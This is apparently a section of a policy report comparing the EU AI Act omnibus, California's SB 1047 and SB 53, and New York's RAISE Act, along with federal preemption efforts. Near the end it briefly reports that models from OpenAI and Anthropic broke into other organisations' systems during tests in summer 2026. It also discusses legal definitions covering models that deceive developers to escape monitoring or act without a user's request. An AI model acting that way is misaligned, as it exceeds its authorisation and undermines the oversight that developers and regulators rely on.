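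The AI Office gained the most, becoming the only supervisor of chatbots and other systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The regulation promises the office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU budget.

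### Why a simplification law added bans

The Commission's proposal contained no new bans. In early 2026, regulators including the Commission, Britain's Ofcom and the Irish data protection authority were investigating AI-generated sexual images, such as those users made with Grok, the chatbot on X. Spain proposed that the Council add a ban to the omnibus. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim but had reservations about drafting or delay. Finland opposed adding any prohibited practices, because longer negotiations would leave companies with less notice before August.

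The deadline that worried Finland also made the omnibus attractive to supporters of a ban. Legislators had to finish it before August, so a ban inside it would become law much sooner than one in a separate proposal. Including the ban may also have made members of Parliament who disliked the postponement more willing to accept it, though the vote doesn't show how many were persuaded this way. The Council's statement on the final text presented the bans as proof that technological progress must go "hand in hand" with fundamental values.

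One ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to apps made to produce such material. They also apply to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material with it and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Measures suggested in the regulation include filtering training data and blocking certain requests. A user breaks either ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material.

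Legislators added these new safety duties for the makers of mainstream image generators during a campaign to cut regulation. The harm was visible, the victims were easy to identify, and providers with good safeguards had little to fear. Few of the high-risk duties have all three advantages.

### Too much, or only time?

Consumer and civil liberties groups considered the omnibus a serious retreat. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the proposal went far beyond targeted changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called it "an unprecedented attack on digital rights", and Joshua Franco of Amnesty International warned that it would further weaken already weak transparency requirements. They wrote this before Parliament and the Council restored registration and part of the literacy duty. Their objection to the delay still applies, and the exemption for systems already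 on the market strengthens it.

Paul Weiss concluded that the omnibus made few meaningful changes apart from the bans, and advised companies to treat it as "a modest delay and clarification". The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, welcomed the proposal but said that simplification alone would not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. This criticism of the economic case is fair, because even the Commission's highest estimate of the savings, €429.5 million a year, is less than €1 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants.

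The Commission told both sides that the changes would make the act easier for businesses to implement while preserving its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the Commission added that the new dates would help ensure that standards were in place before the duties began.

The standards bodies and the Commission will determine whether the tools are ready in time. The regulation requires the Commission to have them ready "in due time", but there is no penalty if it fails. Denmark had wanted guidance at least six months before the duties start. The Commission's deadline for its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is 2 September 2027, only three months before they start. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same case for another postponement and cite this one as a precedent. Colorado also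 postponed its AI law before it took effect, and then replaced it.

### Verdict on each provision

The baseline here is the AI Act as adopted in 2024, except for the AI Liability Directive, which never became law.

| Provision | Final text against the baseline | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Lost entirely | Simplification agenda and no prospect of agreement |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | Weaker: 16 months later, and more systems permanently exempt | Mainly late standards |
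| High-risk duties for products | Weaker: 12 months later | Mainly late standards |
| Marking AI-generated content | Slightly weaker: four more months for existing systems | Companies' need for time to adapt |
| AI literacy | Weaker: companies must support it, not ensure it | Competitiveness argument about compliance cost |
| Registration of exempted systems | Slightly weaker: no summary of reasons | Compliance cost; objections from data protection authorities saved the duty |
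| Machinery | Uncertain until the Commission writes the new requirements | Manufacturers' argument about overlapping rules |
| Other regulated products | Roughly unchanged if the Commission respects the limits on its power | Same argument, with a compromise |
| Mid-sized firms | Weaker: simpler documentation and much lower maximum fines | Competitiveness argument, in line with the Draghi report |
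| AI Office | Stronger: wider supervision and detailed powers | Wish for consistent enforcement |
| Bans | Stronger: two new prohibitions | Public harm from image generators; pressure from Spain and Parliament |

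## From liability to transparency in California: SB 1047 and SB 53

The EU kept most of its safety duties but postponed them, while California's legislature shifted its focus from liability to transparency. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most capable models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, with fines of tens of millions of dollars if their failures caused harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they manage the same risks and to report the worst incidents.

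### What SB 1047 first required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as models trained with less compute that were likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks.

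Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant that it could reasonably rule out the model having a "hazardous capability", which is the ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
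- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of similar severity

A developer that made this determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. Any other developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and follow a written safety and security protocol. It could not start training or release the model while an unreasonable risk of such a disaster remained.

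A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would issue safety standards, review developers' certificates and charge fees. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have to check the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a covered model.

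### Six months of amendments

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described a version that no longer had the benchmark clause and covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million. The cost threshold helped start-ups, but it meant the law would cover fewer models as computing became cheaper. If prices halved, a $150 million training run would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill, although the model would be just as capable.

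The same committee also made the bill stricter by removing the exemption for developers that judged their own models safe. From 2028, its amendments would also have required a developer to obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a model.

Wiener's largest set of amendments came on 15 August. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. Four of the amendments addressed industry's main complaints.

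The amended bill dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division. The existing Government Operations Agency would take over the division's most important duties, which were updating the compute threshold, issuing guidance and regulating auditors. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would oversee this work.

Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury from the bill. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so honest mistakes about a model's safety had never been at risk of prosecution. The change removed an alarming word without weakening safety much, since other laws already punish false filings to public agencies.

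Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" was a larger concession. The earlier text required a protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, where courts compare a developer's conduct with what a sensible person would have done in its place. A developer that took every normal precaution and still caused a disaster would probably have met the new standard, but might have failed the old one. Courts could also consider how the developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. That would encourage developers to keep up with each other, but the standard would be low if all of them were careless.

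The fourth change, made in August, limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The February bill had allowed fines for any violation but restricted court orders against a developer to cases of harm or imminent danger. The August version removed the restriction on court orders, so the attorney general could seek one before anyone was hurt, subject to the usual rule that a court must find a threat of irreparable injury.

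Other changes strengthened the bill. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, instead of sending them only to the state. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings would face fines. In the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), audits were to start in January 2026, two years earlier than the June text had proposed. But the audits were now annual compliance checks, and developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The Assembly passed this version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August.

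### What the letters asked for

In a July letter offering support if the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic proposed "shifting from prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". Under this model, a developer would be liable if its poor precautions led to a catastrophe, but the state would not dictate safety measures in advance.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It worried that the Government Operations Agency could still influence developers through binding rules for their auditors, and that the attorney general could still go to court before any harm occurred. The bill also kept identity checks by cloud providers, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and broad whistleblower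 protections, all of which Anthropic had opposed.

Anthropic asked for the limit on pre-harm enforcement several weeks before Wiener made it, and his change matches the request, which is strong evidence that the company influenced a safety provision. Calvin also attributes the amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, so it is hard to separate Anthropic's effect from that of others. Anthropic's case was only partly about competitiveness. It also argued that AI safety was too young a science for detailed rules, which would be a reason for flexibility even if California had no AI industry to lose.

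OpenAI made the competitiveness argument more directly. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He wanted the federal government to regulate these risks instead. But as Wiener pointed out, a company that moved its headquarters would still have had to comply if it did business in the state, which weakens the warning about departures. Individual engineers might still have preferred to work elsewhere, but Kwon gave no evidence of how many would.

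Venture capital investors said that the bill would burden start-ups. Its direct duties could apply to a start-up only if the company spent a great deal on computing. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that only some whistleblower protections in the amended bill applied to developers below its spending limits. The investors' argument about indirect effects was better. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies release for anyone to download and modify, and those companies might release fewer models if they could be liable for what others did with them.

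Open-source developers shared this concern, and the legislature amended the bill in response. The February bill defined a full shutdown as covering "all copies and derivative models", which no developer could guarantee once others had downloaded its model. The final text covered only copies under the developer's control. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune an existing covered model had no duties as a developer. A developer was responsible for a disaster only if it had caused or "materially enabled" it, so it would not be responsible for harm that a criminal could have done without its model.

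Several Democratic members of Congress from California took the unusual step of opposing a state bill, writing to Newsom on 15 August. The bill was amended the same day, too soon for that letter to have been the cause. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". That objection would have been hard to meet by changing individual clauses, so these members were in effect asking for a different bill.

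SB 53 later met several of the demands that SB 1047 had not:

| Demand | Made by | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm | Anthropic | Mostly met: no fines, but court orders possible | Not met, but fines are small |
| No new agency setting safety rules | Anthropic | Mostly met: an existing agency would issue guidance and regulate auditors | Met |
| No identity checks by cloud providers | Anthropic | Not met | Met |
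| More time to report incidents | Anthropic | Not met: 72 hours | Met: usually 15 days |
| Narrower whistleblower protections | Anthropic | Mostly not met | Largely met |
| Protection for people who adapt open models | Open-source developers | Met: no developer duties below $10 million of computing | No similar spending limit |
| Federal rules instead of state rules | OpenAI | Not met | Not met |

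### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument about uses and models in 2023. Newsom wanted regulation to be based on an empirical study of where AI's capabilities were heading.

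Newsom said much less about competitiveness. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. But he did not predict that companies would leave or that they could not afford to comply. He also rejected the idea that only the federal government should act, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

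Opponents of the bill were more explicit about competitiveness. After the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said that SB 1047 would have put California's place as "the global hub of innovation" at tremendous risk. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly opposed the bill. Newsom had heard the argument, but his veto message does not show that it persuaded him.

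Newsom's complaint about size is a strange reason to veto the bill. If small models can be dangerous, the obvious remedy is to regulate them too, which would have placed more companies under the law. The February bill partly did this by covering smaller models that performed as well as the largest ones, though it would not have caught a specialised model that was dangerous in one field and poor at everything else. The legislature removed that clause, and Newsom then faulted the bill for covering only large models. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

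Comparing SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, with SB 53, which he signed, suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to him than his veto message implied. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties, so it leaves out even more of the small developers he was worried about. Like SB 1047, it doesn't distinguish between basic and dangerous uses. The bills differ most in what developers have to do and how much they can be made to pay.

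His argument about evidence is stronger. A government that doesn't know how large a risk is can reasonably begin by requiring companies to disclose what they know. By September 2025, Newsom also had the expert report he had asked for, and a leading developer supported the new bill.

### The experts' report

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead the working group. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

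The group recommended public disclosure of safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, and stronger whistleblower protections. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden their own research on smoking and cancer. But it did not think disclosure was enough, because developers cannot disclose risks they have not found. It therefore called outside assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base", in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. The group also argued that disclosure checked by outsiders would make developers compete to be safer, since the public could see who was skimping on safety.

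The group's advice on scope was close to Newsom's veto message. It considered training compute most useful as an easy first filter to identify developers that deserved a closer look. It also advised against generic tests of company size, such as revenue, because small companies could build powerful models and large ones might only be experimenting with AI.

### How SB 53 lost its audits

The version of SB 53 that the Senate passed dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. After the experts reported, Wiener added requirements that developers publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened these requirements with his agreement. Developers would have to disclose the danger thresholds they used and whether a model had crossed them. Serious violations would carry higher fines than minor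 ones.

The committee also added annual outside audits, starting in 2030. Its staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Some commenters in the experts' consultation had objected that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. The committee chose 2030 to give the profession time to grow.

It also limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, a figure its staff took from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month. The figure stayed in the bill for less than two months, but it is a rare case in which an official document names the company that supplied a number in a draft law.

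On 5 September the Assembly weakened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes and explained that they were made "to address opposition concerns". Besides removing the audits, they:

- raised the revenue limit for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- removed contractors, including outside testers, from the whistleblower protections
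- let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks of models they use internally, instead of publishing their assessments
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause death or injury
- replaced the attorney general's power to update the law's scope with recommendations by the Department of Technology

The staff's explanation makes this some of the clearest evidence in these laws that opposition weakened safety provisions. The working group had called outside assessment essential, so expert advice can't explain the loss of the audits. The shortage of auditors can't explain it either, since the bill already allowed more than four years for the profession to develop. The higher revenue limit also went against the group's advice.

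It is less clear that competitiveness was the opponents' most important argument. In their September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the technology association TechNet complained about costs to innovative developers and fines for paperwork errors. But they also argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that disclosures could expose trade secrets or help attackers. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, so they had not simply asked for a higher revenue limit. They also failed to get developers 60 days to correct violations before being fined. The July version had allowed 30 days for the least serious violations, but the final law allows none.

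Anthropic supported SB 53, preferring its disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Labour unions, child-safety groups and AI safety organisations also supported it. The trade associations Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright.

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that under a law based only on disclosure, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. It recommended adding a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by requiring developers to follow the practices they publish, but it sets no minimum standard for those practices.

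Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon used it as a model.

### The three texts compared

The last column follows the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
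|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against catastrophe | Must satisfy a duty of reasonable care; published with redactions | Developer chooses its own measures, publishes them and must follow them |
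| Shutdown ability | Required, including copies and derivatives | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Only "as appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
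| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Liability | Fines for any violation; damages | Fines only for harm or imminent danger; damages; court orders | Fines for breaking disclosure or reporting duties, or the developer's own plan |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, excluding labour; 30% for repeat violations | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

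SB 1047 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but SB 53 has no such ban. Under SB 53, a developer could publish a report describing a serious danger, release the model anyway and still comply, provided its own plan allowed the release.

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few respects. Large developers must publish a summary of the risk assessment for every new model. Under SB 1047, they would have published protocols and audit reports but kept most test results private. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document even if nobody has been hurt, which SB 1047, as amended in August, would not have allowed.

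Under SB 53, smaller developers of frontier models have to publish a basic report about each model and report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it. SB 1047 would have treated that company like any other developer if its model had cost enough to train.

### A stolen model under both laws

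Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, using $200 million worth of computing. Intruders copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, but nobody has been hurt yet. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Under SB 1047, the company would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if the theft had demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. The attorney general could have demanded the company's full safety protocol and latest audit report. If the theft had happened because the company neglected the required security measures, it could have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and a claim for damages. It would not have been liable if its security had been reasonable.

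Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company does not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The state may therefore not learn of the theft during the weeks when it could still warn likely targets.

Three months later, criminals use the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The company must report this within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger. If it fails to report, or if it had not followed the security practices in its own published plan, it can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of its annual revenue. If the plan promised very little and the company kept those promises, it has not broken this part of the law. The patient's family could still sue under ordinary negligence law, as they could have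 under SB 1047.

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, but neither company clearly had a duty to report this to California. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have included a loss of control that damaged property, which might have been enough to require a report.

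The narrower definition will also limit what California can learn from the law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the developers, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. A low count of incidents could mean that few dangerous ones happened, or that many happened but few injured anyone. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's scope are also due by 1 January 2027, but its mandate does not cover the definition of an incident.

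## The call for one uniform rule: New York's RAISE Act and federal attempts to override state laws

Ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, with an almost exact copy of SB 53. Technology companies had complained that differing state laws would hold American developers back. In Washington, the Trump administration and its allies were using the same argument to seek preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress has not enacted preemption, and the leading federal bills of December 2026 would leave stricter state laws in place.

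### The patchwork and the race with China

Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against the bill's sponsor Alex Bores, called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". It said such laws would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade association, also warned of a growing patchwork and harm to economic competitiveness in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, and objected on legal grounds to vague liability and compelled speech.

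The race with China is a serious argument only against rules that delay a model. The RAISE Act clause most likely to cause a delay was a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The argument was weak against most of the other clauses, such as the duty to report incidents.

Some opponents also objected on behalf of about 9,000 start-ups. The blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* replied that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything, because the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training computation.

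New York's leaders answered that states were acting because Congress had not. Hochul's spokesperson said the state was leading "in the absence of federal leadership on responsible AI". Congress's inaction is a good reason for a state law, but it doesn't explain why New York's should differ from California's.

Another reply is that a large developer can follow the strictest rule everywhere. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley thinks one compliance programme for both states is feasible if it accounts for the differences. Following the strictest rule works well for deadlines and published documents, but less well for separate state filings and fees. Because developers offer the same model across the country, a New York ban on releasing a model would in practice also determine what people in Ohio could use, unless the developer left New York.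 Someone who objects to that has a reasonable case for a national law.

### What the legislature had already removed

The RAISE Act lost two of its main protections before Hochul changed it. The March 2025 first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required an annual outside audit and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. It allowed fines of up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for a repeat violation.

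By 12 June, when the bill passed both chambers, legislators had removed the audits and the whistleblower section. They had also replaced the percentage-based limits on fines with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. Both methods give the same limits for a developer that has spent $200 million, so the change lowered the maximum fine for any developer that had spent more.

CSIS attributes the loss of the audits to fierce opposition. Bores told MultiState that the whistleblower section was dropped because New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in it. Cooley lists both removals among the changes Hochul's amendments made, but both provisions were already absent from the version that the New York State Senate published as passed in June, which is the baseline for judging what she changed.

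### Hochul's rewrite

In the second week of December 2025, Hochul sent the legislature a proposal that replaced the entire text of the bill with that of SB 53, with minimal changes. Lapowsky (2025) first reported this in the AI newsletter Transformer. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law that "was always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling. Another saw little difference between the proposal and a veto. The largest developers already had to obey the same rules in California, so the main gain would have been to let New York's attorney general punish them too.

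AI companies and start-ups had urged New York to follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. But Hochul went further in that direction than the local industry had asked. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

One source guessed that Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores, which began that week, had "scared" Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations influence her decisions. Hochul's memo approving the bill objected on legal grounds that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That was a fair criticism of the release ban, which left "unreasonable risk" undefined.

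She also said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", which is the patchwork argument. The companies had asked for alignment before she proposed it, and she copied the text they wanted, so there is strong evidence that the argument shaped the law. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step "toward reducing patchwork policy". There is much weaker evidence that fear of China influenced the governor.

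Since New York could not change California's law, it could align the two only by weakening its own. But companies could have complied with both laws without alignment. SB 53 does not require developers to release dangerous models, so obeying New York's ban on releasing them would not have broken California's law.

### The compromise

Legislators at first refused the rewrite, then negotiated changes to it. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December on condition that the legislature replace it. The replacement, chapter amendment S 8828, appeared in January, and she signed it on 27 March 2026.

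The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also made it start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened, whereas Hochul's version required certainty, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Safety plans must now describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, while California's law requires them to describe how it "approaches" each one. The table follows the amended text published by the New York State Senate.

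| Provision | June 2025 text | Final text, March 2026 | Final text against SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | No special rule | Same |
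| Dangerous models | No deployment if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Same |
| What counts as an incident | Includes stolen model weights or unrequested behaviour, if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury | Same |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Stricter: California usually allows 15 days |
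| State office | None; the attorney general and the homeland security division receive reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules | Stronger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | Higher for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Weaker |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | One year later |

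The switch from computing cost to revenue matters most for young companies with rich investors. A start-up that spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million would have had every duty under the June text. Under the final text, it has only the lighter duties that SB 53 gives smaller developers, and the state cannot fine it for neglecting them. The new test also covers some companies that the June text would not have applied to, such as a firm with $2 billion in revenue that trained a frontier model for $80 million.

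The legislature kept the 72-hour deadline but accepted California's narrower definition of an incident in place of its own June definition, so the deadline covers fewer incidents.

The later start also meant that the law was not in force in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The June text would have applied from 19 March 2026 and, like SB 1047, would have counted some unrequested behaviour by a model as an incident. The developers could have argued that the break-ins did not demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm, or that their tests fell outside New York. Still, the state would have had a much stronger case for requiring a report than it will have under the final text.

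### The clause about DeepSeek

The June text also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one so that it performs similarly. The bill's sponsors wanted this clause to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. When Hochul's draft left it out, a source told Lapowsky, "They just let China off the hook." City & State made a similar point about the revenue test, since Chinese developers generally earn less than American ones. Exempting Chinese developers would be an odd outcome for a campaign that invoked the race with China, because rules that bind only their American rivals add to the Americans' disadvantage.

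But the clause would probably not have covered DeepSeek anyway. The main duties applied only to a developer that had spent more than $100 million in total on the final training runs of its frontier models. CSIS puts the reported cost of DeepSeek's R1 at $6 million. At that price, a company would have to train 17 such models before those duties applied. The true cost of developing R1 seems to have been much higher, but the June text counted only final runs, not the experiments before them. CSIS also pointed out that developers might find ways other than distillation to make small models dangerous.

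### Where New York gained

The legislature lost some protections by accepting California's text, but it gained others. The final law adopts SB 53's duties to publish summaries of risk assessments and to tell the state about risks from internal use, and it lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan. It also lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

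In creating the new office, New York goes further than California. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay the office's running costs. More importantly, the office can write rules, and the law invites it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It might use this power to ask for reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, though a developer could argue in court that the legislature chose a narrower definition.

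The same power could undo some of the uniformity that Hochul wanted. Two laws with nearly identical wording can end up requiring different things if one state's regulator keeps adding requirements and the other's cannot. The law contains a partial remedy, also copied from California. If a federal rule on reporting incidents is at least as strict as New York's, the office can let developers follow the federal rule and send the office copies of their reports, which would avoid duplicate work while keeping the state's protection.

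New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers less than California's SB 53 does because it has no section on them. CSIS calls this omission a missed opportunity, since such protections impose little burden and are widely accepted. Most major developers are in California, where SB 53 protects their staff, but an employee in a New York office would have to rely on general labour law.

### The moratorium

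The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in President Donald Trump's 2025 budget bill. It offered no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. After the House passed the ban, the Senate Commerce Committee published a version that used $500 million in new broadband funding to pressure states, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

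Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Senator Ted Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

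The Senate vote count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium on state AI regulations. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) explains that Republicans had a slim majority and Democrats were united, so a handful of Republican rebels were enough to defeat the measure. Once it was doomed, its supporters had little reason to vote for it on the record. The rebels objected over deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, not catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who led the effort against the moratorium with Blackburn, also said that the vote would allow work on a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership". Both sides therefore claimed to help the United States compete.

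The proposed moratorium had no visible effect on the RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed the bill on 12 June, while the Senate was still considering the moratorium.

### The executive order

Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry preemption that autumn and considered the annual defence bill, but Congress passed that bill without it. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the White House presented as a step toward a national policy framework. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed other agencies to consider withholding federal money from states with laws they judged onerous.

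An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Only Congress can, or a court that finds the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Davis Wright Tremaine considered the California and New York laws prime targets for the task force, which the Justice Department announced on 9 January 2026. Lawyers at Alston & Bird saw the laws' disclosure rules as a possible weakness, because making companies publish internal assessments raises a question of compelled speech. If courts accept that argument, replacing bans with transparency requirements will have made these laws easier to challenge. Companies can also sue, as xAI has done over Colorado's law.

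The order did not weaken the RAISE Act. Hochul had sent her rewrite two days before Trump signed the order, and the negotiations that followed made the text stricter. She knew an order was coming, because Trump had announced it that week, and she may have thought a law matching California's would be easier to defend. But she was defiant in public when she signed the bill, writing, "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI." The order did not deter Illinois either. By June 2026 the state had approved SB 315, which requires the outside audits that New York and California had dropped.

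### From preemption to federal rules

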